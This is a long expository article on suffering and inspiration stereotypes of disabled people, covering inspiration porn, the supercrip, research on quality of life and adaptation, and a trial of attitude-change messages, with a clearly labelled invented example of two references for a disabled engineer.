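# Suffering and Inspiration Stereotypes of Disabled People and the Assessment of Their Work

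## What are suffering narratives and inspiration narratives about disabled people?

A suffering narrative portrays a disabled person's life as mainly one of misfortune, pain or loss. An inspiration narrative presents a disabled person as admirable for living or working with an impairment, and critics call it "inspiration porn". Both are common in charity appeals, advertisements, news stories and everyday talk. *It should just be about sport!*, a study of how Italian Paralympic athletes see their own press coverage, describes two similar frames as dominant in the media: the hero who overcomes an impairment through extraordinary feats, and the pitiable victim who needs help. *Developing Disability-Focused Pre-Health and Health Professions Curricula* warns lecturers that students usually react to pictures of disabled people with pity or inspiration, and advises them to avoid triggering either.

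### Impairment, disability and ableism

An impairment is a lasting difference or limit in how a body or mind works, such as deafness or a spinal injury. "Disability" is a broader term, and people disagree about what it covers. In the medical model, disability lies in the person's injury or condition, and the remedy is treatment, rehabilitation or effort. Disability activists oppose this with the social model, in which people with impairments are disabled largely by barriers that other people put up or fail to remove, such as a flight of stairs, a broadcast without captions or an employer's prejudice. Stella Young, an Australian comedian and journalist who used a wheelchair, explained the social model by saying that "smiling at a flight of stairs" has never turned it into a ramp.

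Few scholars now hold either model in its pure form. Silva and Howe (2012), in *The (In)validity of Supercrip Representation of Paralympian Athletes*, treat disability as arising between an impairment and the world around it. They borrow the word "predicament" for the impairment itself, meaning a difficulty that a person might want to reduce but cannot fully escape. This view acknowledges pain and fatigue, which a ramp cannot remove, without reducing disability to them.

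Ableism is prejudice or discrimination against disabled people, including when it is meant kindly. *Affects of ableism in medical education* draws on scholars who argue that hope and pride can uphold an ableist order just as pity and disgust do.

A professional assessment is a judgment of someone's work, skills or qualifications against the requirements of a job or field. An engineer who gets a load calculation wrong should receive an unfavorable assessment, whatever her colleagues think of her character.

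### Pity and the telethon protests

Charities have long used the suffering narrative to raise money. They have to give strangers a reason to donate, and an obvious one is that the disabled person in the photograph has a bad life that money could improve. This appeal presents the disabled person as someone to whom a terrible thing has happened and the donor as the one who can act. Telethons make the same appeal over many hours of television.

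In 1990 and again in 1992, disabled activists gathered outside the studios of the British broadcaster ITV and tried to keep its telethon off the air. They wore T-shirts with the slogan "Piss on Pity" and sold thousands of them. The phrase probably came from Alan Holdsworth, a folk musician who performed as Johnny Crescendo. The activists objected to the portrayal of disabled people as helpless and burdensome, and to how little say disabled people had in it. They wanted inclusion in society on their own terms, which private donations could not provide. Barbara Lisicki, one of the organizers, had said on BBC television in 1989 that people who make someone "an object of charity" will not see that person as an equal.

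People can use the slogan and still accept that some impairments hurt. Lisicki's argument is about the relationship pity creates between two people, and it also applies fairly easily to employment. A manager who hires someone as a good deed has little reason to find out how good that person is at the job.

### The supercrip and "inspiration porn"

The best-known figure in the inspiration narrative is the "supercrip". The word combines "super" with "crip", a slang term for a disabled person that some disabled people have reclaimed. It seems to have started in the disability rights movement of the 1970s as a jibe at disabled overachievers. In *Reevaluating the Supercrip*, Schalk (2016) traces supercrip stories back further, to publications of the early 1900s that promoted the abilities of blind people, and connects them with the freak show, where audiences paid to wonder at unusual bodies.

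Sami Schalk, a disability studies scholar, thinks critics use the word "supercrip" too loosely, often to dismiss any positive story about a disabled person. She sorts the stories into three types. In the "regular" supercrip narrative, someone does an ordinary thing, such as playing a sport, and the story treats it as remarkable because of their impairment. In the "glorified" narrative, the feat would be exceptional for anyone, such as climbing a mountain. The "superpowered" narrative appears mostly in fiction, where a character's special abilities are somehow connected to the disability. Schalk also lists the devices these stories use: superlatives, close examination of the body or mind, constant comparison with nondisabled people, omission of negative emotions, and emphasis on personal qualities over social conditions. She says these devices vary with medium and genre, so a newspaper profile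 and a superhero comic need separate readings. Because the label describes a way of telling a story, it doesn't apply to the disabled mountaineer herself, whose climb could also be described in a plain report of route, weather and time.

Young popularized the phrase "inspiration porn", which may have circulated on blogs since 2006, in her 2012 article "We're not here for your inspiration". The article appeared in *Ramp Up*, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation's online disability magazine, which she had edited since 2010, according to the Victorian Government's biography of her. Her typical example was a picture of a disabled child doing something ordinary, such as drawing or hitting a tennis ball, above a caption like "your excuse is invalid".

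Two years later, in her Sydney talk *I'm not your inspiration, thank you very much*, Young explained why she had chosen the word "porn". She said such images objectify one group of people for the benefit of another. The nondisabled viewer looks at the child, thinks that things could be worse, and feels better about life. When Young was 15, someone in her small country town wanted to nominate her for a community achievement award. Her parents replied that she hadn't achieved anything. She got good marks, helped out in her mother's hair salon and watched a lot of television. She said none of this would count as an achievement "if you took disability out of the equation".

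That phrase also serves as a rough test, though it works better on some images than others. *Inspiration Porn is Not Progress, It's a New Kind of Oppression* (crippledscholar, 2015) divides the pictures into two groups. The first shows disabled people, often children, doing everyday things, and the second shows disabled people doing something noteworthy, such as reaching a high level of athletic fitness. Without the disability, pictures in the first group would show nothing to admire. A picture of a very fast runner would still show a very fast runner, but its caption ("What was your excuse again") uses her to motivate the viewer. The same post disagrees with Josephine Fairley, who had argued that these images must be progress because they put a positive spin on a subject that people had mostly seen as negative.

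Jan Grue, a Norwegian disability scholar, defined the term more strictly in 2016. In his definition, inspiration porn represents disability as "a desirable but undesired characteristic", usually by showing one person's impairment as a visible bodily deficit that the person can and must overcome through physical prowess. The paradox seems to be that the audience admires what disability brings out in the person on the screen but would never want to be disabled themselves. The definition fits a runner on carbon-fiber legs better than it fits the young Stella Young, who nearly got a prize without displaying any prowess.

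Grue also noted that inspiration porn echoes the disability movement's own calls for empowerment and affirmation, though at first sight it belongs with the medical model and its personal tragedies. This overlap is awkward for critics of inspiration porn. A slogan such as "Yes I can" would suit a protest banner, and the most celebrated inspirational advertisement of the period used the song of that name.

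### Channel 4's "Superhumans"

The British broadcaster Channel 4 held the rights to the 2012 London Paralympics and wanted its coverage to change how the country saw disabled people. Its early campaign was called "Freaks of Nature", a phrase one of the athletes says in the trailer. Channel 4 defended the phrase as praise for people set apart "by their staggering ability, not their disability", but some disability activists were appalled.

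Silva and Howe examined the campaign's documentary, *Inside Incredible Athletes*, and found that it used superlatives, searched for secrets inside the athletes' bodies, and repeatedly compared them with nondisabled people. For example, the film traces the breaststroke mastery of Liz Johnson, a swimmer with cerebral palsy, to a secret "deep inside her brain", where it says one hemisphere has compensated for damage to the other. Silva and Howe find it more plausible that her brain adapted to twenty hours of swimming a week. Both explanations may be partly true, but the film's draws attention to a marvel rather than to her training, which is what a coach would want to know about. In another scene, scientists measure two wheelchair rugby players and call their results exceptional, but the comparison is with *untrained* wheelchair users, beside whom almost any serious athlete would look exceptional.

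For the Games, Channel 4 switched to the slogan "Meet the Superhumans". *Analysis of the Coverage of Paratriathlon and Paratriathletes in Canadian Newspapers* reports that the writer Liz Crow objected that the slogan restored a ranking among impairments, with amputees on high-technology prostheses at the top. The 2016 sequel, "We're the Superhumans", had a cast of more than 140 disabled people, 39 of them Paralympic athletes, and a band of disabled musicians who played "Yes I Can". This time Channel 4 deliberately mixed elite sport with daily life. The film won the top film prize at the Cannes Lions advertising festival in 2017.

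The mixture is what drew much of the criticism. MediaCommons' *All Too Superhuman* (2018) observes that the advertisement managed to combine the astonishing supercrip with praise for ordinary acts, and complains of "magical thinking", as though self-assertion could stand in for social change. Neal (2022), in *Analysis of disability representation in We are the Superhumans by Channel 4*, a student essay that goes through the film closely, applies four criteria that Grue proposed for recognizing inspiration porn:

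- Individualization turns a matter of social barriers into a private struggle. Neal hears it in the song's endlessly repeated "I".
- Mystification makes disabled people strange. The word "superhuman" does this when it covers everyone in the film, shoppers included.
- Devaluation shrinks what counts as an achievement. In a one-second shot, a woman balances on one leg to fill her car with gas, and the editing places her among cheering stadium crowds as if the two events were on a par.
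- Objectification makes people into instruments for someone else's uplift. Several wheelchair users pass across the screen in quick succession, and the camera never shows their faces.

Neal's reading is persuasive about the gas station but less so about the whole film. A viewer could take the same cut as a joke, or as a sign that Paralympians buy gas too. Disabled people disagreed about the film. The writer Lucy Catchpole, a wheelchair user whom Neal quotes, took "yes I can" to mean "I am a failure", since she could do nothing like the stunts on screen. The activist Penny Pepper asked, "Let us be ordinary". But Alvin Law, who was born without arms and plays the drums with his feet in the opening scene, defended the film. He said he had been showing people an extreme since 1981 to get them to move to the middle. Finding out whether audiences do move would take experiments rather than close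 reading.

### The low expectation behind both narratives

Critics trace both narratives to the same premise, that little can be expected of a disabled person's life, even though pity and admiration feel very different to the person offering them.

The low expectations in the suffering narrative are obvious, since nobody would look for good work from a life that consists mainly of loss. In the inspiration narrative, they have to be inferred from the praise. Someone who congratulates a woman for doing her own shopping must have expected that she would not manage it. Silva and Howe argue that expectations of disabled people are so low that any positive action may bring praise, and Schalk, in a passage that Neal quotes, traces the regular supercrip story to "the ableist assumption that people with disabilities do not do these things". On Young's account of the viewer's response, the inspiration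 narrative contains the suffering narrative, because the picture of the child cheers people up only if they already believe that the child's life is worse than theirs.

The argument is strong for ordinary acts but weakens as the acts become harder. The trailer for *Inside Incredible Athletes* mentions 109 goals in 111 games, and nobody needs a low opinion of disabled people to be impressed by that. Silva and Howe concede that not every success story is a stereotype and that the line can be very difficult to draw. Kelly's article for the charity Disability Rights UK, *Why is inspiration porn entrenched in our attitudes towards disability?*, quotes a man whose career has often involved the Paralympics and who often feels inspired after talking to the athletes. He sees a problem only when people use the word for "very simple everyday activities".

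Some everyday activities are also harder than they look. A Portuguese advertisement for the 2008 Paralympics shows a double amputee in a wheelchair who has to haul himself over a car parked across the sidewalk. One version thanks the public for the obstacles that got the team into shape for Beijing. Admiring him for the climb requires no assumption about what disabled people can do, because the badly parked car is what makes it hard. The critics' premise therefore fits a large class of inspiration narratives, probably the most common one, but not every expression of admiration for a disabled person. Psychologists have another reason to separate admiration from respect for ability, since people can rate a group high on good intentions and low on competence.

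### Two references for one engineer

The following example is invented. Ines Duarte is a civil engineer who uses a wheelchair. She has spent six years at a firm that designs small bridges and has applied for a senior post elsewhere. Her manager writes a reference. In one version he sees her life chiefly as suffering:

> Ines has had a great deal to bear. Since her accident she has lived with difficulties most of us can hardly imagine, and I know some days are very hard for her. We have done what we could to make things easier, and she has always been grateful. I very much hope you will give her the chance she deserves.

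In the other he finds her inspiring:

> Ines is an inspiration to our whole office. She has never let her wheelchair stop her. She is at her desk before most of us, always with a smile, and whenever I feel like grumbling about a deadline I look across at her and think again. You will not meet a braver person. Any firm would be lucky to have her.

The second letter is warmer and most applicants would prefer it. But Young's test leaves very little of it standing. Without the wheelchair, Ines is a cheerful woman who gets to work early. Either letter would serve equally well for an accountant or a pastry chef. After reading both, an employer who needs a senior bridge engineer still does not know:

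- which bridges Ines has worked on, how large they were, and which parts of the design were hers;
- what the independent checkers found in her calculations, and how she dealt with it;
- how well she knows the design codes and the analysis software;
- whether her schemes could be built for the money, and what she did when the ground turned out softer than the survey had promised;
- whether she holds the license that the post requires, and whether junior engineers learn anything from her;
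- what she does badly.

The job also involves site visits, where the wheelchair might matter. An employer could reasonably want to know how Ines carried out inspections and what arrangements worked, if she is happy to share that. Both letters discuss her disability at length, but neither covers these practical details.

A professional assessment might say, "She designed the foundations of a 40-meter footbridge, and the checker found two small errors, which she corrected the same day." This is less flattering than "you will not meet a braver person", but far more useful to someone deciding whether to let her design a bridge.

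The invented pair of letters illustrates the problem but is not evidence that real managers write this way. Evidence is needed for the claim that suffering and inspiration narratives displace professional assessment, so that someone who should be judging the work tells or hears a story about the worker instead. Young had an anecdote that fits this claim, though it concerns only one boy. During her teacher training, she had been explaining defamation law to a high school class for twenty minutes when he asked when she was going to start her speech. Wheelchair users who came to the school usually gave motivational talks, and he was still waiting for hers.

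Displacement could happen in the writing, when a manager, a teacher or a language model (an AI system that learns from large amounts of text how to produce text) describes a disabled person's courage and leaves out their work. It could also happen in the reading, if the reference describes the work fully but the reader judges it differently after first learning about the person's wheelchair. Or the narrative could be harmless. If Ines's manager had added a full page about her bridges, the line about his deadlines would only have taken the employer a few seconds to read. The word "inspiration" in a reference is therefore weak evidence of displacement. The claim depends on whether assessors judge the same work differently or in less detail once they know about the impairment.

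## How well does the suffering narrative fit what disabled people say about their lives?

Many disabled people, including people with serious impairments, describe their lives as good. But researchers who follow large numbers of people over time find that becoming disabled lowers life satisfaction, often for years. The suffering narrative is true of some disabled people's lives, but it is a poor guide to any particular disabled person's life.

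### The disability paradox

Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, asked why many people with serious and lasting disabilities report a good life when most outside observers consider their daily lives undesirable. They held semi-structured interviews, which use prepared questions but allow free answers, with 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 percent said their quality of life was good or excellent.

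That narrow majority is enough to refute the idea that serious disability always makes for a bad life, but nearly half of the group did not give such an answer. Albrecht and Devlieger aimed more to explain these answers than to count them, so the percentage is a shaky estimate for disabled people at large. They argued that quality of life depends on a balance between body, mind and spirit, and on harmonious relationships with other people and the surroundings. They found that this was also true of people who rated their lives as poor.

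Others doubt that the good ratings are a paradox. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* summarizes the objection of Koch, who suggested that social support, money, personal outlook or ways of coping could account for them. The ratings are surprising only if one assumes that an impairment largely determines how a life goes.

*A Matter of Taste?* studied people with ALS (a disease that gradually paralyzes the body) who live with a feeding tube. It argues that when these people rated their lives, they reported the good things they still had and treated their limitations as plain facts of life. They did not weigh the good against the bad or compare the present with the time before the illness. Constant pain, fatigue and the loss of communication were different, because they got in the way of having good experiences at all. If that is right,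 physical ability is a bad measure of how well a person's life is going, and pain is a much better one.

### Can the answers be trusted?

Some of the recovery in how people rate their lives after becoming disabled could reflect lowered standards, but there is good evidence that not all of it does. *Does Happiness Adapt?* (Oswald and Powdthavee, 2007) gives the example of someone who rates her life "a happy 7, bearing in mind that I am disabled", so that her 7 means less than her neighbor's. Oswald and Powdthavee, two economists, concede that nobody can fully rule out this kind of shift. But they point out that people with long-standing disabilities still give lower ratings than others, which would be odd if they had completely changed what the numbers mean. Scores on a questionnaire about psychological distress also improve some time after people become disabled.

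The doubt is more serious where people have had little chance to compare their lives with others. *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome*, a review of 39 studies, found that adults with Down syndrome rated their lives higher than their caregivers did. One explanation in the review is that these adults had a narrow range of experience and were content with what they knew. Another is that the caregivers judged these lives by comparison with their own. Only seven of the studies clearly reported a good quality of life.

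Outsiders' ratings are no more reliable. In *It must be awful for them*, Lacey and colleagues (2006) found that ratings of life with lung disease depended heavily on who was answering and how the researchers set the task. Interviews reveal more about a person's life than a number on a scale does, and so do disabled people's own posts on Reddit, which researchers have compared with posts written by language models.

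### What happens after people become disabled

Panel studies question the same people every year, so they can show whether those who become disabled during the study become unhappy and then recover, or stay contented throughout. Psychologists call this recovery "hedonic adaptation". A survey that questions people only once cannot distinguish it from having been contented all along.

In a 1978 study of lottery winners and people with spinal cord injuries, the injured people's answers were above the neutral point of the happiness scale. But they were still significantly less happy than the comparison group, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick* points out. Writers used to misread the study as proof that adaptation is more or less complete.

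Oswald and Powdthavee used a British panel survey in which people rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7. They counted people as disabled only if they were too disabled to work, and as severely disabled if they were also unable to do one or more everyday activities, such as climbing stairs or dressing. The average rating was 5.28 for people who were not disabled, 4.69 for moderately disabled people and 4.05 for severely disabled people. Only 61 people had at least five consecutive years of answers, so the averages for them are rough, but their satisfaction was about 4.8 before the disability, fell to 3.7 in the year it began, and rose to 4.1 two years later.

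For a firmer estimate they fitted this equation to the whole survey:

Life satisfaction = α₀ + α₁D + α₂P + α₃(D × P) + other characteristics

D is 1 if the person is disabled now and 0 otherwise. P is the share of the previous three years that the person spent disabled. The effect is α₁ for someone newly disabled and α₁ + α₂ + α₃ for someone who was also disabled throughout those three years. If people adapt, the second effect should be closer to zero than the first.

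| Severity and method | Newly disabled | Disabled for the previous three years too | Share of the drop recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, fixed effects | −0.41 | −0.20 | about half |
| Severe, fixed effects | −0.60 | −0.41 | about a third |
| Moderate, random effects | −0.63 | −0.77 | none |
| Severe, random effects | −0.96 | −1.06 | none |

Whether people appear to adapt to disability depends heavily on the statistical method. A fixed-effects model compares each person only with the same person in other years, while a random-effects model also uses differences between people. If those who stay disabled longest were less satisfied to begin with, a random-effects model can make that earlier dissatisfaction look like a failure to adapt.

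The psychologist Richard Lucas independently analysed the same British survey and a larger German one, and found little adaptation. He followed 679 people in one survey for an average of about seven years on either side of the onset of disability, and 272 in the other for a shorter time. Happiness fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations and mostly stayed down. The drop remained when Lucas accounted for changes in income and employment, according to The Incidental Economist's blog post *Adaptation to disability*. Oswald and Powdthavee suspect that he found less adaptation because his method resembles a random-effects model, but they could not fully explain the disagreement.

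Later British work gives some support to both sides. Dickson, Skinner and Forrester-Jones (2024), in *The dynamic effects of becoming disabled on work, wages and wellbeing*, used 27 years of panel data and found that people who become disabled, especially those who stay disabled for long, tend to be disadvantaged already. This is a reason to compare the same people over time. When Dickson and colleagues did so, they still found significant negative effects from both becoming and remaining disabled. Stockel (2023), in *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability*, studied 9,543 people who developed a long-standing illness or disability. Their satisfaction dropped sharply and then partly recovered, by amounts that varied considerably with severity and demographic group.

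Boyce and Wood, in *Personality prior to disability determines adaptation*, found that people who had been more agreeable before their disability regained lost satisfaction faster and more completely. An average recovery of a third of lost satisfaction therefore includes some people who are about as satisfied as before and others who never recover.

All these studies concern people who lost an ability. Dickson and colleagues excluded anyone disabled from birth or childhood. A woman who has always been blind has no earlier, sighted life to miss, so the size of the drop after an accident is little help in guessing how she feels about her life.

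### Why outsiders expect something worse

In 1994 Gerhart and colleagues asked emergency room staff and people paralyzed in all four limbs about quality of life. Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, reports that 86 percent of the paralyzed people rated their lives as average or better, while 17 percent of the staff thought their own lives would be average or better with the same injury. The figures come from a list that Not Dead Yet, a disability group opposed to assisted suicide, compiled to support its case, so one should not assume they are typical. But the gap is large. Emergency staff meet people with broken necks on what may be the worst day of their lives and rarely see them five years later.

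Peter Ubel, a physician who studies such predictions, and his colleagues have examined two explanations. One is a focusing illusion, in which people asked to imagine paraplegia think about their legs and forget the friends, meals and television programs that would stay much the same. The other is that people picture the first weeks and overlook how they would adapt. In the team's experiments, getting people to think about how feelings fade with time made their predictions of life with a disability less gloomy. Drawing their attention to the unaffected parts of life did less.

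Even the exercise on adaptation has limits. In a later test with four chronic conditions, people who had done the exercise were willing to give up as much life expectancy, or accept as high a risk of death, to be free of the condition as people who had not.

Outsiders can also underestimate how much a condition worsens someone's life. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, expected this to happen with conditions that have no clear outward sign, and found that patients in pain rated life with pain as worse than people without pain did. A stranger may therefore underestimate the effect of a bad back on someone's life, while overestimating the effect of needing a wheelchair.

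*Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care* (Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 714 practicing US physicians in seven specialties, 61 percent of those eligible. Although physicians see many disabled people, 82.4 percent of the respondents said that the overall quality of life of people with significant disability is "a little worse" or "a lot worse" than that of people without disability. The figure was almost the same for physicians who had a significant disability themselves or in their family (84.0 percent) as for the others (81.7 percent).

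Iezzoni and colleagues find this troubling and suggest that many physicians may hold biased views. They also consider the term "disability paradox" outdated because it gives people without disabilities the authority to define a good life. However, their headline figure is harder to interpret than it looks because it combines the answers "a little worse" and "a lot worse." A physician who chose "a little worse" with the average in mind could cite the British survey, although its disabled group included only people unable to work. But "a lot worse" would be plainly wrong if the physician meant every patient in a wheelchair.

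The survey is also weak evidence that this belief affects how physicians treat people. Only 56.5 percent strongly agreed that they welcomed disabled patients into their practices, but those who thought disabled people's lives were worse were not significantly less welcoming. Physicians who felt very confident that they could give disabled patients equally good care had about three and a half times the odds of strongly agreeing that they welcomed them. Iezzoni and colleagues did not link any of these answers to decisions about patients.

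The connection is clearer in nursing. Radlińska, Radliński and colleagues (2026), in *Attitudes of healthcare professionals towards persons with disabilities*, reviewed 27 studies and found that attitudes were moderately positive overall but varied widely between studies. Attitudes were worst toward people with intellectual disabilities, and researchers more often reported paternalism toward them and doubts about their competence. Three of the studies, by Desroches and colleagues, covered 652 nurses in the United States and Australia. In each, nurses who rated the quality of life of adults with intellectual disabilities more highly also had more positive attitudes toward caring for them. Because the nurses answered both sets of questions at the same time, it is unclear whether a low opinion of patients' lives worsens nurses' attitudes toward caring for them or whether disliking the work leads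 nurses to think worse of patients' lives.

### Is disability bad for people?

Low incomes, inaccessible buildings and other people's behavior could explain disabled people's lower average satisfaction, so the lower average does not show that impairments themselves make people's lives worse. Philosophers have argued at length about whether they do.

In *The Minority Body* (2016), Elizabeth Barnes defends the mere-difference view, which holds that having a physical disability does not by itself make a person worse off. Gay people may fare worse than straight people in a hostile society, but it doesn't follow that being gay is bad for anyone, and Barnes thinks disability is similar. She accepts that a disability can be bad in particular respects. A deaf person may reasonably regret being unable to hear music, yet have a life that is no worse on the whole. A disability can also be bad overall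 for one person and good for another, depending on what else is true of them.

Barnes relies a good deal on what disabled people say about their lives. An obvious objection is that people learn to prefer whatever they can get. She replies that this explanation assumes that disability is bad, which is what it is supposed to prove. In the fable, the fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, and we doubt him because we already think grapes are worth having. Unless we already know that disability is bad, we have no more reason to explain away a disabled person's contentment than that of someone in any other minority.

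On the opposing view, disability usually makes life worse even when society treats disabled people justly. Abilities such as sight give access to many good things, and a painful impairment would still hurt in a fully accessible city. Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu, who criticize Barnes, also argue that if disability were only a difference, making someone disabled should be no great harm, yet almost everyone thinks it would be terrible. Barnes answers that one can condemn it as a drastic interference in another person's life, and that *becoming* disabled may be hard even if *being* disabled is not. Her answer is convincing for adults, who have to rebuild their habits and plans, but less so for newborn babies, who have none. Few people think that curing a baby's blindness would be an equally objectionable interference, although some Deaf people object to giving small children cochlear implants.

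The panel studies cannot settle the question, because both sides would expect satisfaction to fall when someone becomes disabled in a society full of barriers. *Three-year trajectories of global perceived quality of life for youth* describes a slightly more informative study, in which Emerson and colleagues used an Australian survey to match disabled and nondisabled people on past adversity and access to resources. Disabled people had lower well-being before the matching, but the difference disappeared once the two groups had similar social circumstances. This supports Barnes's view, at least for the people in that survey, but it does not show that the same would hold for someone with constant nerve pain.

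Chronic pain is the hardest case for the mere-difference view. Some impairments hurt, some are exhausting, and some get worse every year. Poverty and barriers also cause distress, and much of the hardship that Dickson and colleagues found began before the disability. A viewer who sees an unhappy disabled man on a telethon cannot tell how much of his unhappiness comes from his spinal injury and how much from unpaid rent.

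Some disabled people do suffer, but the suffering narrative goes wrong when it leads people to expect that all of them do. Claiming that all disabled people are happy would be another stereotype, and it would suit anyone who wanted to avoid paying for pain clinics or ramps. The inspiration narrative already tends toward that stereotype, since Schalk identified leaving out negative emotions as one of the devices used in supercrip stories.

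### From a hard life to a low opinion of ability

It is also a mistake to infer from someone's supposed suffering that the person cannot do much. Silverman, Gwinn and Van Boven (2015) tested something close to this inference in *Stumbling in Their Shoes*. They studied disability simulations, exercises in which nondisabled people briefly try out an impairment, usually to gain sympathy for those who have it.

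In the first experiment, some participants did a challenging simulation of blindness, while others simulated a different impairment or none. Afterward, those who had simulated blindness judged blind people less capable of working and living independently than the others did. In the second experiment, one group simulated blindness, another watched someone else do it, and a third did neither. Again, those who had simulated blindness judged blind people least capable. They also predicted that they themselves would be less capable and slower to adapt if they went blind.

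The likely reason, as Ubel's work suggests, is that the participants overlooked adaptation. A person who has just put on a blindfold learns what the first fifteen minutes of blindness are like, without the skills that blind people acquire, such as reading braille or using a cane. The participants apparently judged the abilities of people with years of practice by their own clumsiness. Overlooking adaptation can therefore make blind people seem both unhappier and less able than they are.

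These experiments are the most direct evidence here that imagining hardship lowers judgments of competence. But the participants were judging blind people in general, shortly after a frustrating exercise. They had no blind person's work to assess, and good work might have changed their minds. Silverman and colleagues also didn't test pity itself, since stumbling around a room is a different experience from watching a sad film.

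Suffering can affect work. Pain can shorten a working day, and fatigue can make an afternoon site visit a bad idea. The effect varies with the person, the job and the working arrangements, and a general impression of misery doesn't help anyone estimate it. Ines Duarte, the invented engineer, might be in pain most afternoons and still hand in calculations that need no correction, or she might be contented and get the foundations wrong.

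## What does presenting disabled people as inspiring do to an audience?

Audiences tend to like inspiring portrayals of disabled people, and in a large British experiment one such portrayal slightly raised people's opinion of what disabled people can do. This result is awkward for critics who trace inspiration narratives to low expectations, but the portrayal was of an exceptional athlete. Researchers have studied much less the stories critics object to most, in which people admire a disabled person for getting through an ordinary day.

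The experiments measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse: liking an advertisement or its brand, feeling moved, supporting equality for disabled people, and judging disabled people competent. Words like "effectiveness" and "attitudes" can refer to any of them. Someone may be moved by an advertisement, buy the product and vote for more wheelchair ramps, but still not want a disabled engineer to check a bridge.

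### The Scope trial

Scope, a disability charity in England and Wales, commissioned the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioral science to public policy, to run a trial of campaign messages. *What works to change attitudes towards disabled people* (Nicks, Kiryakova and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned 5,498 adults, about a quarter of them disabled, to read one of seven short texts or none, with at least 659 people in each group.

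Participants then answered questions about disabled people in general. Five of the questions made up a competence score: whether disabled people need to be cared for, are less productive than others, can be as successful as other workers, can take care of themselves, and should face the same expectations as everyone else. The score is the average percentage of favorable answers. Participants who had read a text also reported how it made them feel.

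| Text | Competence | Support for equality | Felt happy | Felt sad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 70% | not asked | not asked |
| Imagining unfair treatment | 66% | 76% | 12% | 68% |
| Actions people can take | 63% | 74% | 53% | 17% |
| "Superhuman" athlete | 62% | 75% | 76% | 9% |
| Things in common | 62% | 73% | 61% | 19% |
| Humor | 61% | 73% | 36% | 43% |
| Injustice | 58% | 78% | 8% | 89% |
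| Facts and figures | 57% | 76% | 10% | 73% |

All seven texts significantly raised support for equality, so reading almost anything about disabled people may be enough to do that. Readers' judgments of disabled people's competence depended more on the content. These rose significantly after four of the texts, including the one about an exceptional disabled athlete, which called her "superhuman", echoing Channel 4's campaign. The largest rise followed a story about a disabled woman called Sarah, which described her work favorably and asked readers to imagine how they would feel if they were treated as unfairly as she was.

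The injustice text made readers sadder than any other text and produced the largest gain in support for equality, but it did not raise the competence score. Only 66 percent of its readers thought that most disabled people can take care of themselves, compared with 72 percent of people who had read nothing. Its readers became more willing to spend public money on disabled people without thinking any better of their abilities, which is roughly what the telethon protesters said pity would do.

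The "factual" text lowered the competence score by two points. Nicks and colleagues call this drop significant in their results, but their summary table marks it as only marginally significant (a p-value below 0.10 rather than 0.05). Most of the drop came from disabled participants, whose score fell from 63 to 58 percent. The text used statistics to show how being disabled affects people's lives and contained no facts about anyone's skills, so the result is no reason to think that a factual account of Ines Duarte's bridges would lower an employer's opinion of her.

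### What the athlete's story changed

Critics had predicted that "superhuman" stories about disabled athletes would convince audiences that anyone can succeed with enough effort, making them less willing to remove barriers. They had also predicted that audiences would treat the athlete as an exception and keep their low opinion of other disabled people.

Neither happened in the trial. Support for funding accessible schools and community centers was 82 percent among people who read about the athlete and 76 percent among those who read nothing. Support for spending more tax money on disability benefits was 68 percent and 62 percent, respectively. Those who read about the athlete also judged disabled people in general to be more competent, although the text was about one woman.

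The answers to individual questions are more mixed. Of those who read the athlete's story, 28 percent thought of disabled people as less productive, compared with 36 percent of those who didn't. This difference accounts for about half of the rise in the competence score. But the two groups hardly differed in the share who thought disabled workers cannot be as successful as others (21 and 20 percent) or who thought we should expect just as much from disabled people (64 and 63 percent). Nicks and colleagues did not correct these comparisons for the number of questions tested, so the overall score is more trustworthy than any one answer. Still, readers of the athlete's story seem to have considered disabled people more productive without expecting more of them.

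Before the trial, Scope's staff ranked eight draft messages by how well they expected each to work. They put the athlete seventh and Sarah last, but these two messages improved attitudes the most overall.

The gains were small, though, and Nicks and colleagues measured them immediately after people read the texts. No text reduced fear of disabled people or improved scores on an implicit association test, which times how quickly people pair symbols of disability with good or bad words. Readers of the athlete's story were not significantly more likely than others to click on a link about supporting equality.

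### Why the researchers still advise against "superhuman"

Nicks and colleagues recommend positive stories about disabled people but advise campaigners to avoid the word "superhuman". They think the word is unlikely to have caused the improvement in judged competence. Sarah's story raised judged competence by seven points, compared with three for the athlete's, although nothing about Sarah was exceptional. Both stories featured a named woman with some social standing, and Nicks and colleagues suspect that this status counteracts the assumption of incompetence. Stories may also be inspiring without a champion. In focus groups on disability sport, Chatfield found that people were most likely to describe relatable circumstances as inspiring.

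Their other reason is that many disability activists dislike the word. One participant who worked in disability activism complained that the athlete's story was "leaning towards inspiration porn".

The first reason is plausible but untested, because no group read the same story without the word "superhuman". Sarah's story also differed from the athlete's in its subject and in asking readers to imagine her feelings, so its success doesn't show whether the word helped or hurt. The second reason does not depend on the experiment. A campaign for disabled people can reasonably avoid a word that many of them find insulting, especially if using it probably doesn't help the campaign.

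The trial is also a weaker test of inspiration porn than it first appears. Its text reported a sporting achievement and added one extravagant adjective. As Nicks and colleagues point out, it did not describe the athlete as having overcome her disability, suggest that being disabled made her better, or treat everyday tasks as inspiring. This is close to what Schalk calls the "glorified" supercrip narrative, where the feat would impress anyone. The result therefore counts against a blanket objection to heroic stories, but it doesn't show what happens when a disabled child is presented as a hero just for holding a tennis racket.

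### Admiring the achievement or the impairment

Several critics have proposed ways to tell the two kinds of admiration apart. Much like Young, a writer for Autostraddle, an online magazine, recommends taking the disability out of the story and seeing whether the praise still makes sense. The Ruderman Foundation's *A Paralympic Balancing Act of Non-Sensationalized Promotion* proposes replacing disabled people with another group in the sentence. A promotional video for the American Paralympic team was titled "We Compete With The Same Passion". That title would sound odd if it were about women, because nobody supposes that women compete with less passion.

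Both tests work well on captions but badly on feats that an impairment makes harder, such as the Portuguese amputee's climb over the parked car. A fair test has to account for difficulty, most simply by varying difficulty and disability separately.

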